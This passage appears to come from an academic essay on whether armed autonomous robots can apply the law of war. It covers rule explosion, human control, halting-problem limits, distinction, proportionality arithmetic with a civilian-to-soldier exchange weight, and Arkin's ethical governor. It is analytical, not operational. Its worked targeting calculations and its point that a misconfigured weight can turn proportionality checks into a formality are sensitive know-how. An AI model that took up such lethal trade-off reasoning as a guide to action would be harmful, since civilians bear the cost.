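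### How many situations there are

Part of the case against fixed responses is that the number of possible situations grows too quickly for people to review each one. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 situations, which a lawyer spending ten seconds on each could review in under three hours. Thirty facts allow 1,073,741,824 situations, which would take the same lawyer about 1,500 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

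Thirty facts are not many for a street. The robot might need six just to record whether a person is armed, in uniform, running, bleeding, very young or carrying someone. The order of events also matters, since a man who picks up a rifle and then drops it is behaving very differently from a man who drops it and then picks it up. If the robot checks just ten facts at three successive moments, there are 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 possible sequences, or 1,073,741,824, the same number as for thirty facts checked once.

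A designer can write general rules instead of listing every situation, so this is a good argument only against lists. The rule "never fire on anyone whose hands are up" depends on one fact and covers half the situations, or 536,870,912. Each further prohibition based on a different fact covers half of what remains. Ten such prohibitions leave 1,048,576 situations, and the rule "otherwise, hold fire" covers those. Eleven rules can therefore cover a billion situations, including many that no designer anticipated.

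A robot with these eleven lines never fires. If other rules require it to shoot, they can conflict with the prohibitions. Two rules that each depend on a single fact will both apply in a quarter of the table, or 268,435,456 situations. If they require opposite actions, the designers have to rank them and hope that the same ranking is right in all of those situations.

Holding fire is also not always safe. If a ship's gun holds fire against a missile because the missile looks unusual, the crew may die. Sometimes a robot must act to prevent harm. Lin and colleagues describe a robot that has already started an automatic firing sequence when a noncombatant wanders into the line of fire. The robot will kill him if it continues the sequence.

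### The medic and the false medic

A good rule can also fail because the robot can't tell when it applies. Lin and colleagues ask how a robot that had to protect humans under Asimov's First Law would know that a medic holding a knife over a fallen fighter isn't about to hurt him.

Suppose an armed robot guards an aid station under orders to shoot anyone who attacks the wounded. Its sensors detect a person with a blade kneeling over a man who is bleeding and hardly moving. The person could be a medic cutting away a sleeve or an attacker about to cut the man's throat. The rule is sound, but according to Lin and colleagues, the robot would have to understand a great deal about context, exceptions to rules and human psychology to apply it, and somebody would have to keep its knowledge up to date.

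The designers could add a medic's armband to the list of facts, with a rule to spare anyone who wears one. That would protect real medics, but enemy fighters could also put on armbands, even though the law forbids it. They would have a strong reason to do so once they noticed that the robots spare people who wear them.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, warn that enemies can exploit an army's moral standards, for example by using human shields or hiding fighters in hospitals. This seems to be the best support for the claim that designers won't foresee everything. Engineers can gradually fill the gaps in a robot's rules by studying a complicated environment for years, but on a battlefield the enemy is also studying the robot to find the gaps that remain.

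### Leaving the decision to a person

The premise that robots will become more autonomous depends on how much autonomy armies choose to buy. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticize the argument that robots will inevitably play a larger role and must therefore have moral reasoning. Lin and colleagues presume that the development of fighting robots will go ahead, but even they call it "a policy decision" whether to put machines in situations where soldiers now have to use their best judgement.

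An army could use robots but leave the moral decisions to people. Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO propose designs in which people and machines work as a team, and a machine may carry out a moral decision but not make one. A commander might decide before a surveillance mission that a drone must not fly low over civilians, or an operator could watch the flight and take over when civilians appear.

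In another variant, the machine itself recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and refers it to a person. The robot at the aid station would send a soldier the picture of the kneeling figure with the blade and wait for an answer. It would need some ethical sensitivity but wouldn't have to work out what to do.

The option fails, however, in much the same conditions that make armies want autonomy. Van Diggelen and colleagues list three: the radio link may break or be jammed by the enemy, events may move too fast for a remote operator, and there may be too many machines for the available people. They also insist that a person needs enough time and information for control to be meaningful, and a soldier who receives the picture two seconds before the blade comes down has neither.

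In one very small study, eight soldiers walked through a virtual town on a treadmill with simulated, unarmed robot dogs. Their mission was to rescue the victims of an explosion and look for whoever had caused it. Several soldiers wanted to keep control but did not want the extra work of approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The study measured how much control the soldiers felt they had, not whether they made good decisions. Both complaints would probably be at least as strong if the robots were armed and the radio was being jammed.

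### Restricting place, time and target

An army can simplify the robot's surroundings instead of making the robot cleverer. If twenty of the thirty facts never vary where the robot works, because no children, medics or hospitals are there, the number of situations drops from a billion back to 1,024.

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe Goalkeeper, a ship's anti-missile gun made by the defence company Thales. It can fire autonomously, but crews already limit that mode to open water and fast incoming missiles, where the target is easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The same policy on land might allow armed robots on open battlefields and ban them from cities. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its "moral operational design domain". They add that for some systems there may be no such conditions, which amounts to a ban.

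Lin and colleagues discuss a similar idea from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who suggested using combat robots only in "kill boxes". These are zones of heavy fighting where commanders loosen the rules of engagement and presume that civilians have fled. They also report a proposal by John Canning, of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, that robots should attack weapons and not the people holding them. Sharkey doubted this would work, because a robot might not be able to tell a weapon from a child's ice cream cone.

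Limits on time can be just as important. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo with a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a particular kind of ship. People choose the target in advance in both cases, but the torpedo arrives soon after the crew fires it, when what they knew about the target is probably still true. The mine may not explode until after a ceasefire. People who make a decision earlier know less about the situation in which the machine will carry it out.

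Lin and his co-authors think basic rules will be enough for early robots with narrow missions. For the foreseeable future, they recommend making sure that a robot "only enters situations in which its character can function appropriately", where "character" means the dispositions its makers have given it. In their view, then, armed robots need functional morality only if armies send them to operate autonomously in places too complicated for fixed rules, and armies can decide not to do that.

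Restricting where robots operate does not fully protect civilians. Commanders may presume that civilians have left a kill box, but some people are too old or ill to leave, and others return for their animals. Lin and colleagues would allow armed sentry robots around a secure site only with safeguards for cases such as a child wandering in. They compare the remaining risk to that of a guard dog.

Either a person or the robot also has to keep checking that the restriction still holds. A person needs a working link to the robot to do this, while the robot would have to recognise civilians, which is part of the ability the restriction was supposed to make unnecessary.

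The enemy may also leave open ground. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and the American soldiers below don't know whether families are inside. They can call in artillery or an air strike, approach the building and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw.

Approaching is probably the best way to spare the families without giving up the position, but it exposes the soldiers most. It is therefore the job an army would most like to give to a robot, but a rule that keeps robots out of towns would forbid that. Van Diggelen and colleagues see this as a moral drawback of a blanket ban, since it can leave soldiers in the line of fire when a machine could have gone instead. This is the strongest reason for wanting robots that can assess a street, though it does not show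 that anyone can build one.

### What engineers can and cannot predict

Military machines do behave unexpectedly. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. Lin and colleagues use the accident to show that robots can fail on deployment, but functional morality probably would not have helped. If a fault lies between the computer and the gun, the gun can keep firing even when the computer correctly judges that it should stop.

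Some limits on prediction are mathematical. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a moral choice that no computer can always get right, even with complete information. An engineer with a villainous past delivers new software for a railway switch, along with its full source code. The software might contain a hidden trigger that would send a train towards workers on the track. A robot guard must keep the engineer in custody if any possible input would make the software do this, and release her otherwise.

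The proof depends on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If a tester could always determine this correctly, someone could use it to write a contrary program. The contrary program would take any program's code, use the tester to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and then do the opposite. It would run forever if the result was yes and stop if the result was no. When the contrary program is given its own code, the tester's result is wrong either way, so no such tester can exist.

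Englert and colleagues then turn the halting problem into a question about the switch. For any program P, the engineer could write switch software that receives a signal, counts its characters, and runs P for that many steps. If P has stopped by then, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise, it sends the train down the safe track.

This software always finishes promptly because it never runs P for longer than the signal's length allows. But a signal that kills the workers exists if and only if P eventually stops. A guard who could correctly judge all switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

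In a military version of the scenario, drones land on suspicious self-driving cars, read the autopilot's code, and must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious.

The result is correct, but Englert and colleagues overstate it when they describe one situation in which a robot provably cannot decide. They prove that every robot guard will misjudge some program or never reach a verdict on it, not that there is a single program that every guard fails on. For example, a guard that arrests everybody is right about all the malicious programs.

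The story also requires a perfect record, with no innocent engineer in custody and no guilty one free. Real safety engineers can simply refuse any software that they can't verify. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers supply a formal proof with each program, which a computer can check. (An actual computer also has finite memory, so the question about its software has an answer that one could find in principle by going through all its states, though there are usually far too many.)

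To decide whether the figure with the blade is a medic, a robot has to consider what its cameras can see and what people with blades usually do. Like most battlefield decisions, this doesn't require searching through every possible input to an arbitrary program. Englert and colleagues admit that their cases may be rare and artificial, and they don't claim that a human guard would do better.

The theorem is more useful when applied to the robot's own software. No automatic checker can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever execute the instruction to fire. That gives some support to the premise about prediction. But engineers can choose a program that is simple enough to check, which favours a short set of fixed rules over an elaborate procedure for assessing situations.

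### Whether an assessing machine would do better

A robot that makes its own moral assessments has to outperform fixed rules in situations that nobody foresaw, using the same cameras and image classifiers. If the classifier labels a medic beside a wounded man as an attacker, the robot will shoot the medic to protect the wounded man, however carefully it weighs their lives.

The machine does have some advantages. When its evidence is thin, it could move to get a better view or wait a few seconds for a bandage to appear. This helps only if the machine detects its own uncertainty, and a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label when something is unlike anything in its training images.

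We can learn little about this problem from the early prototypes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reviews the main systems that researchers had built to reason explicitly about ethics. These systems need an earlier stage that turns raw information about the world into facts they can reason about. The medic gets into trouble at this stage, but in the case studies it was either very simple or missing, because the researchers supplied the facts ready-made. Arkin's group, which built the targeting software mentioned earlier, called it "a major assumption" that a machine could discriminate accurately between targets "despite the fog of war".

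Lin and colleagues say that robots must learn because nobody can program them for every eventuality. But they also doubt that anyone can predict what a robot will learn, since engineers who could predict it would just program it in. A robot that learns may therefore handle unexpected situations better but be harder to predict. In a novel situation, a robot bound by rules may do something horrible by following them, while a robot that relies only on its own experience has no guidance if that experience doesn't cover the situation. Lin and colleagues favour combining rules with learning.

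ETHAN, a research system for unmanned aircraft that Dennis helped to develop, normally relies on behaviour that engineers have tested or verified beforehand. In exceptional circumstances, its planner proposes new courses of action and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people. The system then chooses a course of action using a ranking that people fixed in advance.

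According to Dennis and Fisher, the developers used model checking, a method that systematically explores a program's possible states, to verify that ETHAN picks a plan that breaks a principle only when every other available plan is worse. The part that chooses can therefore remain predictable even if the planner is not. But the proof does not check whether the planner's labels are correct. If the planner marks a crowded field as empty, ETHAN will follow its ranking correctly and still land the aircraft on the crowd.

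## Whether a machine can apply the law of war

ETHAN can choose between bad options because people have already ranked its principles. The designers of an armed robot would also have to pick principles for it, and moral philosophers have never agreed on a set. Lin and colleagues considered programming such a robot with Asimov's laws, Kant's theory of duty or the calculation of utility, but settled on the law of war and the rules of engagement instead.

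### Moral theories as programs

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being. Armies want armed robots in order to injure some human beings, so Lin and colleagues conclude that Asimov's laws don't apply to military robots.

A more suitable list of rules could also inherit faults from Asimov's laws. A robot that brings someone a glass of contaminated water may do harm without knowing it, so Asimov tried limiting the First Law to harm that the robot knows about. But a criminal could then divide a murder among several robots. One places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it, and none can tell that it is helping to kill anyone. A modern targeting system could fail in the same way if one program picks out a building, another assigns a weapon and a third steers it there.

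Under Kant's theory, people must act only on a maxim (a statement of what one is doing and why) that they could will everyone to follow, and must never treat a person merely as a means. A programmer would have to decide how the robot should describe its actions before the robot could test them against these rules. "Shoot an enemy soldier" and "shoot a man who is asleep" can describe the same shot, but testing the two descriptions might give different results.

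Lin and colleagues also object that strict duties ignore consequences and that Kant's theory doesn't suit a machine built to obey. A military robot could choose the means to its goals but not the goals themselves, so it would lack autonomy in Kant's sense, and any question about its ethics would become a question about its commander's ethics. They call this second objection "apparently conclusive".

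The argument seems to show only that the robot couldn't be a moral agent in Kant's sense, which functional morality doesn't require. Engineers can still give a duty such as "never shoot prisoners" to a machine that has no goals of its own.

A utilitarian robot would predict the consequences of each option and choose the one that does the most good overall. If it has five possible actions and people can react to each in ten ways, it must assign a value to 50 outcomes after one round and 6,250,000 after four. Lin and colleagues warn that it may not finish in time.

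They also object on moral grounds that the sum can favour an injustice, such as executing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot. In war, it could favour bombing the families in a village so that the local fighters surrender sooner. The law of war forbids this no matter how many lives an early surrender would save.

Combining the theories doesn't remove the difficulty. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a rescue robot that can reach only one of two groups. If the robot must choose by consequences, it has to go to the larger group, but if everyone has a right to an equal chance of rescue, group size alone doesn't determine the choice. Spiegel asks how people can implement values in machines when they have no consistent theory of their own.

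### The law as a stand-in for morality

Lin and colleagues avoid that question by having the robot obey the law of war and the rules of engagement "as a proxy for a full-fledged morality". Engineers would then have written rules to work from, and wouldn't have to settle whether any general moral rules exist or how law relates to morality. They also argue that it wouldn't matter here if morality varied between cultures, because the US military would use its own code anyway.

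The law of war contains parts of the moral theories set aside in its favor. The ban on attacking civilians works like a strict duty. Proportionality requires forecasting consequences, but only those of a single attack, so the forecast is smaller than the one a utilitarian robot would need.

One drawback of using the law in place of morality is that the law permits things many people consider wrong. An army may lawfully bomb a barracks full of sleeping conscripts who never wanted to fight. It may also carry out an attack it expects to kill civilians, as long as the expected harm isn't excessive.

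Lin and colleagues justify this second permission with the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions that have both a good and a bad result. Such an action can be permissible if it meets four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The good result comes from the act and not from the bad result.
- The good result is important enough to make up for the bad one.
- The person acting foresees the bad result but does not intend it.

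A robot has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but engineers could check whether its plans depend on civilian deaths. The software could recalculate the outcome as if every civilian escaped. If the attack would still achieve its goal, the civilian deaths are a side effect. If it would succeed only by killing civilians and terrifying the survivors, the deaths are a means, and the robot should reject the plan. The check can't reveal whether the commander who set the goal hoped for those deaths.

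Obeying the rules can also be the wrong thing to do. Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA* (2026) describes how, in 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty was supposed to pass the alert to his superiors, but he decided the computer was wrong and did not report it. A robot programmed to always follow its orders would have passed the alert on.

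Lin and colleagues argue that a robot's strictness would help if a commander issued rules of engagement that broke the law of war. They say a properly programmed robot would refuse to follow them, whereas soldiers are trained to follow all orders. The contrast is overdrawn, because soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. The robot would also need the relevant law in its program. Lin and colleagues give the example of an order permitting attacks across the border of a country that the army is not at war with. A robot that checked only for civilians near its target would not detect that the order was unlawful.

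The other drawback is that somebody has to interpret the law. Lin and colleagues concede that its rules are much more complex than Asimov's and leave room for vague or contradictory instructions. This matters more for some rules than for others.

### Distinction

A classifier can learn to recognise objects such as rifles, helmets and trucks. But to comply with the duty of distinction, a robot has to determine a person's legal status, which often depends on facts the image doesn't show.

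In *What Comes After Geneva?*, Reed describes a discussion at a drone school near Kyiv about attacking medical evacuations. Medics wear uniforms and may carry light weapons to defend themselves and the wounded. They keep their protection from attack unless they act outside their humanitarian role to harm the enemy. So a classifier could correctly detect a uniform and a rifle without determining whether the person is a lawful target.

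An ordinary infantryman who helps carry a stretcher gains no medical protection, although the wounded man on it is protected. Reed thinks such distinctions make sense in law but are extremely hard for a hurried operator to draw from a drone's limited view.

Reed's own journey back into Ukraine is an even harder case. He entered as a civilian, in a vehicle normally used for humanitarian work, with a drone he intended to fly. Film of an attack on the vehicle could easily have passed for evidence of an attack on a humanitarian mission. Reed says no short video could have shown whether he was taking a direct part in the fighting at that moment.

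The same problem comes up with civilians who never touch a weapon. A man who carries shells to a mortar crew is taking a direct part in the fighting and a man who brings the crew bread isn't, but from the air both may look like men carrying heavy sacks. A civilian's status can also change with time. A farmer who plants a roadside bomb at night is a lawful target while he does it, but if he goes back to just farming the next morning, he regains his protection, even though he looks the same.

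Wounded and surrendering soldiers raise the opposite problem, because they still look like the enemy. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says machines don't understand contextual signals the way a human does, so the risk of misidentifying a target is very high. In The Nation's *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots*, Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School and Human Rights Watch says distinction depends on gauging intention from clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language.

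Both are lawyers assessing the technology, and neither cites a measured error rate. Still, however good its software is, a drone will not hear anyone's tone of voice from a hundred metres up.

A person's status can also change after launch. In Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross notes that a combatant may surrender or be wounded, and civilians may enter the weapon's area of operation. A weapon that identified its target correctly at the start would have to keep checking until it could no longer turn away.

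Even a fairly accurate classifier can be dangerous in a place with few fighters. Suppose it correctly flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians. In a district with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, it flags 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so only 28 per cent of the people it flags are lawful targets. On a battlefield with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, it flags 855 fighters and 5 civilians, so more than 99 per cent are lawful targets. The share of correct flags in a battlefield test would therefore greatly overstate the share to expect in the district.

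The German research institute GIGA claims that the autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan can't reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban environments. This is plausible, but the claim covers different kinds of weapons. WGCU describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. If so, some of the mistakes would also be the operators'.

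### Proportionality

Lin and colleagues are more hopeful about proportionality, partly because they define it differently from the legal rule. They describe it as using no more force than a military goal requires, so an army may use artillery to drive the enemy off a hillside but not a nuclear weapon. They find it easy to imagine a robot calculating the minimum force at least as well as a person. But the legal rule compares the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage, so an attack can violate it even when it uses the least force needed to achieve the goal.

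In an invented case, a drone finds a mortar in the courtyard of a house. The mortar is shelling soldiers on a nearby road and will kill an average of five if nobody stops it. A missile would have an 80 per cent chance of destroying the mortar, so a strike would save an average of 0.8 × 5 = 4 soldiers.

The drone can't see into the house. From heat readings and the time of day, its software estimates a 50 per cent chance that the missile would kill no civilians, a 20 per cent chance that it would kill one, a 20 per cent chance that it would kill three and a 10 per cent chance that it would kill eight. The expected number of civilian deaths is:

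(0.5 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.1 × 8) = 1.6

A cheap computer can do this instantly. To decide whether 1.6 civilian deaths would be excessive, though, the robot also needs a value for *w*, the number of soldiers' lives that count as much as one civilian's life. The harm is excessive if 1.6 × *w* is greater than 4, that is, if *w* is above 2.5. The robot would therefore fire with *w* set to 2 but not with *w* set to 3. The law of war does not specify which setting is right, or that lives should be traded in this way at all.

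The example also makes the robot's task easier than usual, because military advantage usually isn't measured in lives. The target might be a bridge whose loss would delay an attack by six hours. Lin and colleagues ask whether an army may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will die too, or if the strike will do $10 million of unnecessary damage. They say a robot may need specific numbers to determine when a strike is allowed, and that nobody has supplied them.

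The average also leaves out how likely each possible death toll is. A strike with a 2 per cent chance of killing 80 people and a 98 per cent chance of killing nobody has the same expected toll as the mortar strike, 1.6 deaths. Many commanders would regard the two strikes as very different decisions, but a robot that used only the average would treat them as equal.

Small errors in the estimates can change the result. Suppose the chance of killing eight people is really 20 per cent and the chance of killing nobody is 40 per cent. The expected toll rises to 2.4, and the robot with *w* set to 2 should hold fire, since 2.4 × 2 is more than 4. The mistake about who was at home would have led it to fire, even if a lawful value for *w* exists and the robot was using it.

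The missing number matters less when the robot has other options. Suppose the drone also carries a large bomb and has detected people leaving the house.

| Option | Soldiers saved on average | Civilians killed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Missile now | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Missile in 15 minutes | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| No strike | 0 | 0 |

The robot can reject the large bomb without a value for *w*, because the missile saves just as many soldiers and kills fewer civilians. It could then score each remaining option by subtracting *w* times the civilian deaths from the number of soldiers saved. Waiting gets the best score for every *w* between about 0.67 and 8. Two designers could disagree tenfold about the value of a civilian's life and still build robots that made the same choice here. Their robots would choose differently in the first version of the case, where the robot had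 to fire immediately or not at all.

Lawyers usually deal with the lack of a number by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Engineers could put hundreds of invented cases to experienced officers and fit *w* to their answers. But if the officers disagreed, the robot would make thousands of decisions using an average that perhaps none of them agreed with.

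Whoever sets the number could also deliberately set it badly. Infobae warns that bad leaders could configure military AI to put military advantage above everything else. In the mortar case, that would mean setting *w* close to zero. The robot would still run a proportionality test, but only as a formality, and its records would show that every strike had passed.

### Precautions when the robot is unsure

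Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. A robot that had to be certain would never attack anyone, so its designers would need to choose a level of confidence below which it must hold fire.

Before giving up on a target, the robot could look again. In the district with 20 fighters, a person the classifier has flagged once has a 28 per cent chance of being a fighter. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also flags that person, the chance rises to 88 per cent. This increase depends on the checks being independent. A shovel that looked like a rifle in the first image will probably look like one in the second, and the robot would then become more confident without gaining any new information. A different angle or type of sensor would help more.

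The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and a robot can do some things that a soldier can't reasonably be asked to do. Lin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Michael Walzer's stricter version of double effect, which Arkin adopted for his work on robots. Under this principle of double intention, attackers must not intend to harm civilians and must also try to reduce the risk to them, even if this increases the risk to themselves.

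The principle does not specify how much risk a soldier must accept. Lin and colleagues ask how close a soldier must get to a target, and how reliable a guided bomb must be before a pilot may drop it from a safe height. A robot makes the question easier because it has no life to lose, so it could walk up to a house and look through the window.

An army that programmed its robots to hold fire whenever they were unsure might lose many of them. Lin and colleagues put the cost of a robot at anything from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and they note that an enemy could capture an intact robot and reprogram it. They expect some compromise between protecting civilians and protecting the robot, so the designers would also have to decide how much risk to civilians to accept in order to protect a robot.

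The robot could also ask a person. According to Lin and colleagues, the law of war and rules of engagement generally require human "eyes on target", in person or through a camera. They give this as one reason for the general ban on landmines, since nobody is watching when a mine goes off. They also suggest that a target-recognition program, if tested well enough, could arguably serve as a proxy for human eyes.

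This suggestion works better for identifying a type of object than for taking precautions. The engineers who built the program may have looked at thousands of trucks, but they have never seen the street where a particular truck is about to be attacked, and they can't see that a school bus has just stopped beside it. The program itself would have to detect the bus for the duty to cancel an attack to have any effect.

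### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's replies

Lin and colleagues cite Noel Sharkey, among other experts, for the view that designing a machine that can tell combatants from non-combatants is too difficult, particularly when insurgents pose as civilians. His example of the ice cream cone suggests he doubts that a robot could even recognise weapons reliably, which is the easier part of the task.

Arkin's replies are mostly about how a robot acts when its information is uncertain. He argues that it can be more conservative than a soldier because it has no instinct for self-preservation and doesn't need to shoot first. He also thinks robots could satisfy the principle of double intention better than humans, who are understandably reluctant to risk their own lives for strangers. His standard is that robots do better than human soldiers, not that they be perfect.

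Lin and colleagues give an example that favours Arkin. A robot enters a building where terrorists are known to hide, and a girl runs towards it, chasing a ball. A frightened soldier might shoot her. Lin and colleagues think the robot may be less likely to attack because it feels no fear.

Because the robot has no fear, it has more time, which helps if it can use that time to identify her as a child. As with the medic at the aid station, extra time won't help if the classifier is wrong with high confidence. Arkin's argument therefore meets Sharkey's objection only when the robot can detect its own uncertainty or can wait for evidence that settles the matter.

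In some cases, a robot can hold fire until someone shoots at it. It can then judge people by their conduct instead of their appearance, which would help it identify many insurgents in civilian clothes. But this rule would miss a man who plants bombs and never fires a shot. It could also lead a robot to kill people the law protects, such as medics. Reed says some medics now try to shoot down the drones that attack them, and a medic who fires only to defend himself and his patients may keep his legal protection.

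Sharkey's objection seems stronger for a robot that has to find insurgents in a town, and Arkin's reply seems stronger for one that has to decide how long to wait before shooting back. Neither settles how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify under the rule of proportionality. Even a robot that calmly waited until it had the best possible estimate of civilian deaths would need someone to set that limit.

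### A weapon that only refuses

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a much more limited machine, a weapon that would only recognise clearly protected targets, such as marked ambulances, and call off attacks on them. People would still choose what to attack, and the weapon wouldn't judge who was a combatant or whether the harm was excessive.

Operational morality would be enough for the drone described earlier that looks for the red cross emblem, if a person picks its targets.

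The proposal is attractive because people are no worse off than with an ordinary missile if the software fails to recognise a protected target. Suppose soldiers aim 100 missiles at what turn out to be marked ambulances. If the software recognises 80 of them, it spares the people in those 80, and the other 20 missiles continue as they would have without it. A robot that chooses its own targets, however, can mistakenly kill people whom nobody would otherwise have attacked.

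This reasoning assumes that the soldiers would have fired all 100 missiles anyway. If they come to trust the software, they may choose targets less carefully and fire more often, and the 20 failures could become 40. The software can also make the opposite mistake and let lawful targets escape. The weapon would have spared Reed's vehicle with the drone inside, and enemy fighters would soon have a reason to paint red crosses on their trucks.

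The weapon also can't protect anyone from an army that doesn't want to use it. Reed describes a clip in which a drone struck several men loading a wounded person into a vehicle marked with a red cross. The attack looked intentional to him, and the people who posted the clip had set it to music. Software that recognised the emblem could have prevented the attack only if the drone's owners had chosen to install it. The same kind of software could also be used to select targets, as in the swarm that WGCU imagines killing everyone wearing a red sweater.

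### Encoding the Geneva Conventions

In November 2026, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, The Economist reported that experts think it is "possible to actually encode the Geneva Conventions into AI weapons", but that such proposals are "not on the table", according to The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’*.

Whether this is true depends on what "encoding" means. Storing the text is easy, and some of the rules would make reasonable instructions for a machine, such as a ban on attacking a hospital whose location is already on a list. But the list would have to be up to date, and the machine would have to detect when the hospital had lost its protection. The four Conventions of 1949 mostly protect people such as the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. The general rule on proportionality comes from Additional Protocol I, so a robot that stored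 only the Conventions would lack it. Adding the Protocol would give the robot a rule against "excessive" harm, but the Protocol doesn't specify a value for *w*.

A language model can apply a vague word without anyone first turning it into a number, but a weapon would also have to discover the facts. A written question about whether a strike would be lawful in the story of the mortar in the courtyard supplies those facts, much as Dennis and Fisher found with earlier ethical reasoning systems. A model could get top marks in a law-of-war exam and still fail to detect the people in the house. A test of the whole task would have to start from the drone's images, leave some facts uncertain, and score the model on whether it waited or looked for more evidence as well as on its final answer.

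The model would also have its own exchange rate, even if nobody had written one down. Testers could estimate it by varying the number of expected deaths in the story and noting where the answer changed. If rewording the story alone changed the answer, they would know that the model was not applying a stable standard.

The Red Cross objects on different grounds. In a passage that The Nation quotes, Peter Maurer, then its president, wrote that human fighters understand the law and are responsible for applying it, and that a machine is not. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly describes international law as governing human decisions. On this view, a robot that spared every civilian would be producing lawful results, but the people who sent it would still have the legal duty to judge the attack. (Who answers for a violation is a further question.)

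A commander who knows what a robot will attack can arguably fulfil that duty by choosing a reliable robot, just as a commander relies on a well-made fuse. But someone who launches an autonomous drone at dawn doesn't know about the mortar or the house, and so can't weigh one against the other. At most, that person can judge whether the drone's attacks in that area over the next few hours are likely to be lawful.

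That judgement may be easy for an area of open sea with only warships in it, but for a town it would require confidence in everything the robot might do at every house. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the Red Cross has called for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people and for limiting their other uses to military objectives.

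## Arkin's ethical governor, which checks an attack before it happens

By 2009, Ronald Arkin and his students had written a program that applied a few rules from the law of war to a simulated drone's attacks. They called the program an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. According to Dennis and Fisher, people generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

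The US Army Research Office paid for the work. According to Communications of the ACM, it grew out of a three-part proposal that Arkin made in 2006. The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), described the goal as an artificial "conscience" that limits what a robot does. The prototype ran a series of logical checks, then searched for the least harmful way to attack.

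### Between the decision and the weapon

The software for such a drone consists of many small behaviours running at once, such as following the flight path, avoiding obstacles and attacking enemy vehicles. Each behaviour takes in sensor data and produces a response, and a coordinating function combines the responses into a single action. Without a governor, that action would go straight to the motors and weapons.

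Arkin's governor sits at this last point. When the action is lethal, the governor either lets it through or replaces it with an acceptable alternative or no action. After blocking an attack, it notifies the operator and sends the reason to the planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, first published in 2012, describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on component". An army could in principle add it to a robot it already owned without first proving that all the robot's other software behaved well. Engineers would still have to make sure that no command could reach the weapon without passing through the governor.

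Arkin's second component, ethical behavioural control, works earlier by building constraints into each behaviour so that none proposes an unlawful attack. For example, the behaviour that attacks vehicles could return nothing whenever a vehicle is outside the area where the rules of engagement allow fire. Briggs's (2010) course slides on Arkin's work, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, extend the steam-engine comparison by likening behavioural control to not shovelling in too much coal.

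Behavioural control was much less developed than the governor. Briggs quotes Arkin describing it as "initial thoughts" that would need more research. The group left behavioural control out of the simulations so that the governor would have something to stop, and the drone proposed an attack on every enemy it identified.

A finished version of ethical behavioural control, which constrains each behaviour separately, would still need the governor, because two acceptable proposals can combine into an unacceptable action. One behaviour might choose a large bomb for a truck in an empty field, while another shifts the aim point to avoid smoke. Each choice could be acceptable alone, but together they could cause the bomb to hit a house.

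The full design also includes an adaptor that takes weapons away from a robot after it causes unexpected harm, and a responsibility advisor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presented the advisor as a way to advise operators before a mission.

### Perceptions, responses and constraints

Arkin writes each of the robot's perceptions as a pair, *s* = (*p*, λ), where *p* is a class such as "combatant" or "civilian" and λ is the certainty the software assigns to that class. People set a threshold, τ, for each class before the mission. A behaviour β turns a perception into a response, *r* = β(*s*), but if λ is below τ, the response is ø, meaning the robot does nothing.

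The robot's overall action is

ρ = *C*(*G* × *B*(*S*))

where *S* is everything the robot currently perceives, *B* is its set of behaviours, *G* is a list of weights that make some behaviours count for more than others, and *C* is the function that merges the results.

*L* is the set of all lethal responses, and *E* is the subset that satisfies the constraints taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The governor has to ensure that if the merged response ρ is in *L*, it is also in *E*. Behavioural control applies the same condition to each separate response *r* before the merger. Which lethal responses are in *E* depends entirely on the constraints that people write.

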